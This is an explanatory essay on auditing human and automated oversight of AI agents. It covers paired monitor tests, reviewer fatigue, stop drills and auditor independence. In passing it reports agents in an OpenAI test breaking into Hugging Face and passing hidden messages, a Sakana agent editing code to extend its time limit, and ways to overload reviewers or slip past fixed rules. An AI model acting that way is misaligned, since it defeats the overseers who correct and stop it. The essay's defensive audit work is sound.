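A test gives evidence about the reviewer's work during the weeks of the test. For financial controls, the PCAOB notes that tests over a longer period give more evidence, and so do tests closer to the date management's claim applies to. These aims conflict, because an auditor who waits until December to test close to year-end has only a few weeks left.

Suppose the auditor tests the shop's reviewer from March to May, and management wants to claim at the end of December that the oversight works. The PCAOB standard requires the auditor to decide what further evidence she needs for the months after May. What she needs depends on the risk associated with the control, the strength of the earlier evidence, the length of the gap and the possibility of significant changes since the tests.

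A short test in the autumn would be a good start. With 14 more planted refunds, the auditor has a 99% chance of seeing at least one miss if the reviewer's miss rate has risen to 30%, and a 77% chance if it has risen to 10%. She needs far fewer cases to detect a large rise in the miss rate than to show that the rate is very low.

If management replaces a control before the date of its claim, the PCAOB lets the auditor test only the new one for her opinion as of that date, provided it has been running long enough. If the shop introduces a new review screen with 20 working days left in the year, she can plant 20 cases at one a day. Even if none is missed, the true miss rate could be almost 14%, so the shop might do better to introduce the screen in January.

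The PCAOB also requires auditors to make their tests unpredictable by varying them from year to year, for example by testing at a different time or changing the number and types of tests. A reviewer who knows that the fakes always come in March may be less careful the rest of the year.

The same problem can arise within a day. If the auditor plants exactly one improper refund every day, a reviewer who spots it at ten in the morning can relax for the rest of the day. It is better to give each of the day's 100 requests a 1% chance of being followed by a planted one. About 37% of days will then have no planted requests and 26% will have two or more, but the test will still take 59 days on average.

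### Changes that call for a new test

AI agents can change faster than most financial controls. An opinion article in Gulf News describes an agent that recommends exceptions to purchasing rules for a person to approve. After the controls pass their test, the company connects the agent to new data, gives it another tool or lets it approve some exceptions itself. The test result may then no longer apply to the system in use.

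Test results can go out of date before publication. The evaluation with 720 attempts also covered OpenAI's coding agent, using the versions available on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the results three weeks later, OpenAI had released a new version of its automated reviewer, and Anthropic acknowledged that this could change the results.

For ordinary controls, the PCAOB lists changes that raise the risk, including changes in the volume or nature of transactions, in key staff, and in the control or the process around it. The list needs to be longer for an agent.

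| What changes | Why the old result may not hold | What the shop should test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The agent may make different mistakes or describe bad refunds more convincingly | Cases based on the new model's mistakes |
| Tools | Harm can take a form that the reviewer has never seen, such as store credit | Cases that use the new tool |
| Permissions | The agent can do more without approval or cause larger losses | Whether harmful actions still reach the reviewer, then the most severe cases |
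| Volume | At 200 requests a day, the reviewer has half as long for each | Cases at the new workload, including late in the day |
| Staff | The catch rate belonged to someone else | The new reviewer |
| Instructions | The agent may behave differently, or the reviewer may apply a different standard | Improper refunds and look-alikes under the new instructions |

The shop can apply this list only if it learns of the changes, and a provider may update a model without telling its customers. Gulf News cites a survey, commissioned by the article's own writers, in which only 34% of more than 800 risk, compliance and IT leaders said their organisations keep a formal inventory of AI models. When an outside provider runs part of a company's accounting and the provider's last test is old, the PCAOB has the auditor ask management what has changed at the provider since then. The shop could make that question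 easier to answer by requiring notice of updates in its contract and recording which version was running on each day of the test.

A full test after every change may be impossible. If the provider updates the model every month and a test of the reviewer takes 12 weeks, the shop will never have a current result. An engineer can retest an automated monitor overnight. For a human reviewer, the shop could plant about one improper refund a day all year and use the results from short runs of these cases as a warning.

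For example, the auditor could check each batch of ten consecutive planted refunds once and investigate if the reviewer missed at least three. A reviewer with a 5% miss rate would trigger an investigation in about 1% of batches, or roughly one year in four. If a change raised the miss rate to 30%, each batch would have a 62% chance of triggering one, so the shop would probably find out within a month.

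## How much a second safeguard adds

Suppose that in tests, the shop's reviewer and an automated monitor each miss 10% of improper refunds above $200. Management multiplies the two rates and concludes that only 1% get past both. The shop would then lose $1,560 of the $156,000 in improper refunds that customers attempt each year.

Safety engineers call the use of several layers of protection defence in depth. OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its approach to safety, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes. The multiplication is the usual argument for it, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the layers have to fail independently for the argument to hold. Two controls are independent if knowing that one has missed a case tells you nothing about whether the other will miss it too. The formula that always holds is

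P(both miss) = P(monitor misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the monitor missed)

If the reviewer misses 10% of the refunds that the monitor missed, the combined miss rate is 1%. If she misses half of them, it is 5%, and the shop loses $7,800 a year. If she misses all of them, it is 10%, and she adds nothing. Her own miss rate is 10% in all three cases, so testing the two controls separately can't show which case the shop is in.

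### The paired results from Claude Code

In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, human testers and auto mode's classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so their decisions can be compared directly. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The other counts can be calculated from the totals.

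| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two were independent, the testers would have refused 13.6% of the classifier's 116 misses, or about 16. They refused six, or 5.2%.

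Chance is unlikely to explain why so few refusals fell among the classifier's misses, if each command counts as a separate case. With 143 refusals scattered at random over 1,053 commands, six or fewer would fall among the 116 misses only about once in 500 times.

Analysts of nuclear plant safety have a measure for this, which they use when one operator error makes the next more likely. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write it as

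P(second fails, given that the first failed) = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*

Here *k* is the failure rate without any dependence, and *a* runs from 0, when the actions are independent, to 1, when the second always fails if the first does. If *k* is the testers' overall miss rate of 86.4%, Anthropic's counts give an *a* of 0.62, which means that dependence removed about ten of the 16 extra catches that multiplication predicts. The traditional method treats 0.5 as high dependence, although Yang and Park note that its authors never documented a basis for their values.

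The testers added so little mainly because they missed so much. Even if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have raised the total only to about 953. Dependence matters much less for an organisation that starts with human review and then adds the classifier. The classifier blocked 88% of the commands that testers approved, almost the same as its overall 89%, so the organisation would get nearly the full benefit from adding it.

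The result could be less certain than the odds make it look, because Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands the vendor used. If the vendor used only 20, each would have gone to about 53 testers, and two commands that the classifier always allowed would account for nearly all its misses. The evidence of dependence would then come from two commands that people also happened to find harmless.

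The testers also worked without the classifier. With both controls in place, they would see fewer dangerous commands and know that a program had already checked each command, which could make them less careful. But they might be more careful if the classifier spared them most of the routine prompts. The experiment shows that the two controls tended to miss the same commands in this setting, but it doesn't show how people would behave with the classifier running.

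### Hard cases and shared information

Two controls can miss the same cases without influencing each other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 90% of improper refunds are easy to catch and each control misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each control misses 82% of them. Each control then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, together they miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82², or 6.8%, instead of the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all improper refunds.

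Knight and Leveson found this kind of overlap in software. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, they had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-defence program separately. In a million tests run in 1984, two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if the failures were independent. Some students made the same geometry mistake, forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and caution that their result may not extend to other programs.

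The same thing can happen between a program and a person. A face recognition system declares a match when the similarity of two photographs passes a threshold, and a stricter threshold produces fewer false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces that commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. People accepted 8.5% of the false matches typical of a loose threshold but 21% of those that remained under a much stricter one. They never saw the algorithm's verdict, so they can't have been deferring to it. The strict threshold leaves only pairs of people who look very much alike.

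Stricter thresholds are still safer overall. From the loose to the strict setting, the false match rate fell about a hundredfold, while people's miss rate rose two and a half times. But an organisation that improves its monitor can't assume that the reviewer will keep catching the same share of what the monitor misses. Edakoth and colleagues also found that people's error rates on the hardest pairs differed between algorithms of similar accuracy, so the monitor that performs best alone may not be the best one to combine with a reviewer. They used only 39 different pairs, which makes the comparison between algorithms less certain than the number of participants suggests.

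Some cases are hard only because neither control has the information it needs. If a customer sends back a box of stones, the warehouse logs a returned parcel, and both the monitor and the reviewer see a normal order history. A warehouse scale that compares the parcel's weight with that of the goods might catch this, even though a scale is a much cruder check than the monitor or the reviewer.

### Related models

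Asking several language models to check each action may not make oversight much stronger, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one data set, a pair of models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to make more similar errors, so choosing a better model as the second monitor may not solve the problem.

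Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this by comparing several language models with 174 fixed rules that check the text of an AI agent's action for dangerous patterns. Of the 1,119 actions in the test, 560 should have been blocked.

| Pair of monitors | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
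| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

Of the cases one language model missed, a second model from the same company also missed about half. The overlap was about as large with a model from another vendor. Yang couldn't determine how much of the overlap came from hard cases. Estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method.

A monitor's own miss rate was a poor guide to how much it added to other monitors. Yang took each group of three from four language models and counted the harmful actions that the three missed but one more monitor would block. Across the four groups, the fixed rules blocked 86 of these actions, while the remaining language model blocked 22. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the fixed rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they blocked nothing that any group of three had missed.

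Organisations that add fixed rules can't always estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the rules' miss rate by the model's. Yang detected no dependence between the rules and the models, but had too little data to establish independence. The rules also missed 53% of harmful actions in a set about cloud systems and software deployment, which they were not written for. On a set of risky commands from another research team, their misses overlapped noticeably with the models'. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the monitors. An attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them, leaving only the language model to catch it.

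### A reviewer who relaxes

Two controls can also be dependent because one changes how the other works. A reliable monitor can make the reviewer careless, just as a reliable agent can. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers who trust automated outputs too much stop keeping their own understanding of the task.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured a version of this with an AI reviewer that checked company briefs drafted by another AI. The error rate in the drafts was 30%. When the reviewer was told that it was only 3%, it looked up 7.2 fewer figures on average than when it was told the truth. That reduction matters because, in a related test, the reviewer caught all the faulty drafts with nine lookups but only 48% with three. The experiment isn't direct evidence about people, but it shows how a reviewer that responds sensibly to what it is told can become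 much less effective when that information is wrong.

The evidence about people is less clear. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on the code fell by about a fifth from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects didn't rise over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. However, Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, approving more and commenting less would be reasonable.

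The reviewer at the shop could relax as soon as the monitor starts, and her tested miss rate would then be out of date. If she missed 10% of improper refunds before, and now misses 40% of the 10% that the monitor passes, the two together miss 4%. That is better than the 10% she missed alone, but four times the 1% management expects.

### When more review makes oversight weaker

A new safeguard often gives the same person more to review. The shop might lower its approval threshold, or add a monitor that sends its doubtful cases to the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models how this could let more harm through. The model uses 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which Turan judged dangerous enough to need approval or a block.

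1. A program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run without review, and the rest go to a human reviewer.
2. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until she has done *C* reviews, which is her capacity. After that, each further review lowers her catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%.
3. The model adds up the dangerous actions that ran without review and those that the tired reviewer approved.
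4. Turan repeats the calculation for different thresholds and capacities.

With ℓ for the number of reviews so far, the reviewer's catch rate is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews. Her catch rate is down to half at the 50th review and is a fifth from the 65th onwards. If she reviews all 125 actions, she reviews nearly half of them at that lowest rate.

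| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing more actions helps at first, because fewer dangerous ones run without review. Past a certain point, reviewing low-risk actions takes so much attention away from high-risk ones that reviewers miss more dangerous actions than the extra reviews catch.

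The same formula applies to the shop. Suppose the reviewer has a capacity of 100 refunds a day, which is her current load, and management sends her another 50 a day, spread evenly among the rest. Her average catch rate falls from 100% to 84%. If the added refunds average $50 and are as likely to be improper as the large ones, she stops about 9% less money in improper refunds. If they average $175, she stops about 8% more. The extra review is therefore worthwhile only if it covers enough potential harm to offset the drop in her catch rate.

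An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25 and a policy that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If only 26% of routine actions go to the reviewer, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. But sending fewer actions to the reviewer requires a higher risk threshold, and any malicious action that scores below it would go through without review.

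These results come from a model, not an experiment on people. Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve and states that the result follows directly from it. The model also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes at the start of the day and can't recover from fatigue, for instance by taking a break. Two thirds of the actions are dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, and one person labelled them all. An organisation therefore can't use the percentages in the table to decide how many actions to send for review.

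Experiments on people partly support the model. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on, which fits the model's direction, but their catch rate was far below 100% even at the start. In Ting Yan's experiment, people who decided on ten actions did no better than people who decided on 18. That doesn't contradict Turan, since a person may be able to handle either number. To find her own reviewer's capacity, the auditor could plant cases on days with 50, 100 and 150 refunds and compare the catch rates.

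### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor who receives two separate catch rates should ask for a paired test, in which both controls judge the same harmful cases. The result is a table like the one for Claude Code, showing how many cases both caught, only one caught and neither caught. As with a single control, she should ask for results for each type of case.

The shop can do this easily because the monitor is fast. The auditor runs 590 invented improper refunds through a copy of it, and if it misses 10%, she has 59 misses to plant in the reviewer's queue. These measure the reviewer's miss rate on what the monitor missed, which is the rate used in the formula. If the reviewer catches all 59, the auditor can rule out a miss rate of 5% or more on such cases, so the two safeguards together probably miss no more than about 0.5% of improper refunds. Also planting some refunds that the monitor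 caught would show whether the reviewer does worse on the ones it missed.

The reviewer should do this test with the monitor running and with her normal workload, because otherwise the auditor can't tell whether she relaxes or runs out of attention. If the auditor also tests her on similar cases before the monitor starts, the difference in her results shows how much the monitor has changed her work.

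The auditor also needs to know what counts as a catch. One of the language models in Yang's study often answered "review", which passes the decision to a person. Five of the study's conclusions changed depending on whether "review" counted as stopping the action. At the shop, a refund that the monitor sends to the reviewer is a catch only if she then refuses it. The test should also cover proper refunds, because a second control usually adds false alarms. If each control independently stops 5% of proper refunds by mistake, together they stop almost 10%.

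Paired tests can't confirm the very low joint miss rates that multiplying two controls' individual miss rates tends to produce. If two controls each miss one case in 1,000, management may claim that together they miss one in a million, but the auditor would need about three million cases without a joint miss to support that at 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* similarly concludes that, at the very low failure rates required of life-critical software, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

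Without a paired test, the auditor should credit two controls with no more than the better one's catch rate alone, because together they can't miss more than that one does. For the classifier and the testers, this rule gives 89.0%, close to the 89.6% they achieved together, while multiplying their miss rates gives 90.5%. The rule is safe only if the better control was tested with the other in place. Otherwise, adding the other control may have weakened it since the test.

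## Testing whether an overseer can stop the agent in time

A paired test measures how many improper refunds get past the shop's monitor and reviewer, but it treats each refund as a separate decision. If the agent malfunctions, refusing one refund helps very little, because the harm continues until someone stops the agent and the stop takes effect.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an alert that a monitoring tool had raised on 27 June about suspicious activity on the internal network. Responders traced the activity to agents in one of these tests, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents carried on until 5 July, when OpenAI took offline the server they had compromised.

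OpenAI resumed such tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response knew that agents had been using the server to leave each other messages. The next day, agents found a new way to leave messages, and the break-in followed within a week. The break-in relied on a different software flaw, so stopping the test in June might not have prevented it. But nobody stopped the agents for eight days, even though the alert had worked.

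### Seven steps from alarm to repair

An intervention consists of several steps, and an auditor can look for evidence of each.

| Step | At the shop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone sees an alarm or a surge in refunds | Times of the first faulty refund, the alarm and the first response |
| Understand | She works out what the agent is doing wrong | Records she opened, notes in the incident log |
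| Decide | She chooses to stop the agent or keep watching | Timed entry with her reason |
| Have the authority | She may act alone or has to find a manager | Written rule, access rights, calls to the manager |
| Issue the stop | She presses the button | Time of the command and the account that gave it |
| Take effect | The last faulty refund goes out | Payment provider's list, including payments after the command |
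| Undo | Staff recover the money and inform customers | List of faulty refunds, matched to recoveries |

The auditor should also ask about decisions not to stop the agent, like the one on 27 June, because they leave no stop command in any log.

It can be hard to establish when a stop has taken effect. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the tests that were running. It reported that all work with the model family mainly responsible had stopped by 23 July, but it then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), two members of Congress asked when OpenAI had "fully" stopped the agent.

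Few organisations seem to know how long it would take to stop an AI system. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people in fields such as IT audit and security, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields and found that only 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt one in a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour, according to ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), but that is their estimate, not a measured time. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), a blog post on tianpan.co, complains that compliance reviews check whether a kill switch exists but nobody times it.

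### What each minute costs

If harm occurs at a steady rate, the loss before any recovery is

loss = rate of harm × time from onset to effective stop

Suppose a faulty update makes the refund agent pay 20 improper refunds a minute, each worth $150. Refunds of $200 or less don't need the reviewer's approval, and the daily cap still leaves plenty of room because it is early in the morning. If the stop takes effect after 15 minutes, the shop loses 20 × $150 × 15, or $45,000.

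| Step | Minutes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 | $15,000 |
| Understand | 3 | $9,000 |
| Decide | 1 | $3,000 |
| Reach a manager with authority | 4 | $12,000 |
| Issue the stop | 1 | $3,000 |
| Take effect | 1 | $3,000 |
| Total | 15 | $45,000 |

Saving a minute in any of these steps is worth $3,000, so the shop should start where it can save the most minutes at the least cost. Letting the person on duty stop the agent without calling a manager saves four minutes and requires no new software. An alarm that goes off at more than ten refunds a minute would also save about four minutes, and false alarms would be rare because the agent ordinarily pays about two refunds a minute over an eight-hour day. A stop button that works instantly would save only one minute.

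Stopping the agent quickly matters even more if the rate of harm is growing. If the rate doubles every five minutes, stopping after 10 minutes instead of 15 prevents 57% of the loss, compared with a third if the rate is steady.

The overseer can also save time by stopping the agent before she understands the problem. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs the shop $500 in staff time and annoyed customers, while investigating for ten minutes with the agent still running costs $30,000 if the alarm is real. She should stop the agent before investigating whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 500/30,500, or about 1.6%.

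OpenAI has since adopted a rule of this kind. If the teams that receive a severe alert can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. At the refund shop, 30 minutes would cost $90,000, as much as the daily cap allows, so the time limit has to be based on how quickly harm accumulates. The rule also depends on someone answering the alert. The Next Web (2026) reported in September that people at OpenAI still decided whether to pause, although the company's goal was automatic shutdown for severe problems.

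The time an overseer has to stop an agent is the loss the organisation can tolerate divided by the rate of harm. If the shop is losing $3,000 a minute and can tolerate losing $6,000, the overseer has two minutes. Some harm happens too fast for any person to stop. For example, the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. In such cases only a preventive limit can work, such as a hard cap or a removed permission.

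A limit can also slow the harm enough for a person to act. If the payment system allows at most $2,000 of refunds in any five minutes, the shop can't lose more than $6,000 in 15 minutes. Ordinary refunds come to about $780 in five minutes, so the limit would seldom block them.

### What an overseer can see in time

Noticing and understanding take up eight of the 15 minutes in the example. Fieldwork by Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh, published by Data & Society in July 2026, helps explain why these steps are hard. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks, and they compare three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it as it runs and steering it before it starts.

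Auditing can reveal faults that checking the result would miss. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then combined them, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer passed the test. The team found the fault only when it reviewed how the agent reached the answer.

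Reading the agents' log usually takes too long for an overseer to stop them in time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Monitoring has to rely on signs that a person can interpret quickly. The laboratory's lead researcher checked a plot of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should alternate. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The team didn't watch its agents continuously, so this example shows a useful sign but not live monitoring. The plot can also look normal when an error has shifted every label by one video frame. At the shop, a graph of refunds per minute would reveal a sudden surge within a minute or two, but not losses that build up slowly.

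Steering can prevent some faults, but only if someone foresees them. The team debated how much of the scientific method to include in an agent's instructions. Sparse instructions left the agent to make its own assumptions, while detailed ones could give away so much of the solution that the agent's success proved little. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones.

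The agent must also be unable to change limits set in advance. Passi and Singh describe a research agent built by Sakana AI that had a time limit for its experiments. When experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

Passi and Singh conclude that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They also advise organisations to specify who may halt an agent and revoke its credentials.

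### Cardiac arrest drills

Hospitals also need to respond in time when a patient's heart stops, and some measure their response with unannounced drills. *Inhospital cardiac arrest* (Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2022) describes 36 such drills in Danish hospitals. The researchers put a manikin in a bed on an ordinary ward and told a nurse or nurse assistant that the patient had chest pain and had called for help. Only the nurse manager who had assigned the room knew about the drill beforehand. The other staff knew that drills might happen and that they should respond as in a real emergency. They had to fetch their usual equipment, and cameras recorded them.

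| Interval | Median | Middle half of drills |
|---|---|---|
| Start of drill to diagnosis | 37 s | 27–55 s |
| Diagnosis to first chest compression | 37 s | 18–74 s |
| Diagnosis to calling the cardiac arrest team | 144 s | 71–180 s |
| Diagnosis to first electric shock | 221 s | 181–301 s |

Staff began resuscitation in all 36 drills, but some of the help came late, which a test of whether they responded at all would have missed. In the discussions afterwards, staff explained that important tasks, such as calling the cardiac arrest team, were not done because people assumed a colleague had done them. Two employees at the shop could make the same mistake, each assuming that the other had stopped the agent.

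Drill results seem to be related to outcomes in real emergencies. *Association between cardiopulmonary resuscitation audit results with in-situ simulation* found that higher drill scores were associated with better results for real patients, including faster defibrillation. However, units that failed the drills showed no improvement in any outcome.

The evidence that drills improve performance is mixed. *Improved Code Team Performance and Outcomes* reports that after a children's heart unit introduced drills in 2015, staff gave epinephrine sooner in both drills and real arrests, and more patients survived. *The Impact of Mock Code Simulation on the Resuscitation Practice* also found that staff started resuscitation sooner, but it compared only 13 children before the drills with 19 afterwards. Other changes in care could explain some of the gain in both studies. *Impact of in situ simulation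 training on quality of postnatal stabilization* found that in a newborn unit in Graz, where teamwork was already good, the overall teamwork rating did not rise after 41 training sessions.

Reviews of this research don't settle whether drills improve how teams perform in real emergencies. *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes* found 16 relevant studies, which were too different to combine. *Simulation in the Development of Non-Technical Skills in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* notes that some gains fade and draws no firm conclusion about real resuscitations. An auditor therefore has better grounds for using drills to measure a team than for assuming they will improve it.

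### A stop drill at the shop

The shop can copy the hospitals' basic design, with real staff and a fake emergency. An engineer sets up a copy of the agent to request 20 refunds a minute for invented customers. The requests pass through the shop's usual monitor and alarms, and the payment system discards them before any money moves. If the engineer can't guarantee that no money will move, the drill should take place in a separate copy of the whole system. A drill there would show whether staff can stop the agent, but not whether they would notice the fault on an ordinary afternoon.

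Staff know the shop will hold drills this year, but not when. One manager knows the time and ends the drill if a real problem comes up. The auditor gets the time of each step from system logs, because people under pressure remember times poorly.

She then checks what kept running. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* points out that stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent. The engineer should therefore have 40 refunds waiting in the payment queue when the stop comes, and some claims already delegated to other agents, called sub-agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product that can block the credentials an agent needs as well as stop its process. The auditor can test this by trying the old credentials after the stop.

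Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a similar "stand-down drill" and argues that the drill must cover agents working as a team. It notes that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

At least one drill should test the backup staff by taking place when the usual person is away and the manager doesn't answer the phone. Each drill should continue until staff have listed the faulty refunds, cancelled any that are pending, worked out how to reclaim the rest and decided when the agent may restart.

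Management should write down in advance what counts as failure. At the shop, any of these would be enough:

- nobody notices the fault before the drill ends;
- the stop takes longer than the limit management has set;
- a refund goes out after the stop, from the queue or a sub-agent;
- the person on duty lacks the access or authority to stop the agent;
- staff can't list all the faulty refunds;
- someone restarts the agent before anyone has found the cause.

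If nobody notices the fault in a drill, there is no stop time to record. The auditor has to report these drills separately, or the average will look too good. Unnoticed faults may be common. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch half of 40 simulated attacks in any of ten trials.

The auditor should report the mean response time as well as the median, because one slow response can cost more than several fast ones save. If five drills take 6, 8, 9, 12 and 25 minutes, the median is 9 minutes but the mean is 12. At a loss of $3,000 a minute, the average loss is $36,000, while a calculation from the median would give $27,000.

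A handful of drills can expose a weakness but can't prove that staff nearly always stop the agent in time. By the earlier formula, ruling out a failure rate of 20% at 95% confidence takes 14 drills without a failure, or three and a half years of quarterly drills. The technical part of a drill doesn't depend on surprise, so an engineer can repeat it every night.

### Disruption and rehearsed faults

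Drills interfere with real work. Stærk and colleagues cancelled 30 drills, 12 because patients were acutely ill and seven because the ward lacked capacity, and six others were interrupted. This protected patients, but the completed drills probably took place on quieter days as a result, so the measured times may be better than they would be on busy days.

At the shop, a 15-minute pause would delay about 30 refunds. Other organisations have more at stake, and IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. These organisations can run the drill on a copy of the system or stop a single agent instead of the whole service. But if even a short planned pause would do serious damage, staff will also hesitate to stop the agent in a real emergency, so the organisation needs a way to carry on without it, whether or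 not it holds drills.

Critics can also object that a drill tests only faults someone has thought of. A team that handles a surge in refunds well may not recognise an agent that is sending order histories to the wrong customers. The shop can vary the scenario and plant cases to test whether staff notice other kinds of harm. Once staff notice a fault, the remaining steps are usually much the same, so even a familiar scenario tests whether the person on duty has the authority to stop the agent and whether the stop reaches every sub-agent.

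Some faults will still surprise everyone. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had seen an agent use the improvised message board a month before the June alert. People had noticed the behaviour twice without grasping how serious it was. A rule to pause the agent unless someone can show the alert is false offers some protection, because staff can follow it without knowing what has gone wrong. A drill with an unfamiliar fault can test whether they follow the rule.

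## Who audits oversight and what a finding can say

To run all these tests, the refund shop's auditor needs to open every order history, plant improper refunds in a live queue and call a stop drill without warning. She must also be free to report that the reviewer misses a third of the improper refunds. Few people have that much access to a company and can also criticise it with little risk to themselves. An organisation usually has to choose among its internal auditors, an outside audit firm and a specialist in evaluating AI systems.

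### Independence, access and skill

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board instead of to the managers whose controls they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) analyses ways that developers of the most advanced AI models could use internal auditors, but has no data from actual audits. Most of its reasoning also applies to companies that only use AI agents.

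| | Independence | Access | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Separate from the managers it audits, but still part of the company | Widest, and sensitive data stays inside | Knows the company, may never have tested a monitor |
| Outside audit firm | Separate from the company, which pays its fee | Depends on what data the company will share | Knows how to gather evidence and report it, knows the system less well |
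| Specialist evaluator | Separate from the company, but often works there by invitation | Whatever the company agrees to | Knows how agents and monitors fail, may know little about refunds |

Outsiders may see relying only on internal auditors as "marking one's own homework", as Gomez and colleagues put it. An internal auditor who recently helped design a control shouldn't test it. Surveys cited by Gomez and colleagues show that people trust outside assurance more, but outside firms have their own conflicts of interest, especially if they also sell the company advice or software. Outside audits can also be careless, as at BF Borgers, where one employee signed off a whole audit within seconds.

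Access matters at least as much as independence. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a list of detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. That is close to inquiry, the weakest of the four kinds of audit test. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes a test with much deeper access. Two researchers spent three weeks on the system OpenAI uses to watch its own agents and found several gaps.

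Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might receive into structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (control designs and internal reports), operational (interviews and incident records) and technical (logs, code and monitoring systems). With policies and control designs, the shop's auditor could judge whether the review makes sense on paper, but she can't plant a refund to test it without technical access. A company that hands over only documents therefore limits what any auditor can conclude, however independent, so she should state in her finding what access she had.

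An audit of policies and committees is the cheapest kind, and its results stay current longest because such arrangements rarely change. But it can miss failures in practice. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit bureau that had documented its risks and its incident procedures but left known software flaws unpatched until attackers used them in 2017.

The paper favours co-sourcing, in which the company's own head of audit plans the work and brings in outside specialists for parts of it. This seems right for testing a reviewer, because the job is easy to divide. At the shop, an outside fraud specialist could write the planted claims and keep the list of correct answers. An engineer from the shop would insert them and make sure no money moves. The engineer would need to know which claims are fake, but not which fakes are improper and which are harmless look-alikes, so he couldn't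 tip off the reviewer even by accident. The results would go to the shop's owner, not to the manager who runs refunds.

A small company can start with outside auditors and bring the work in-house later. The British bank Monzo fully outsourced its internal audit in 2018, then combined its own staff with outsiders, and did most of the work itself by 2024.

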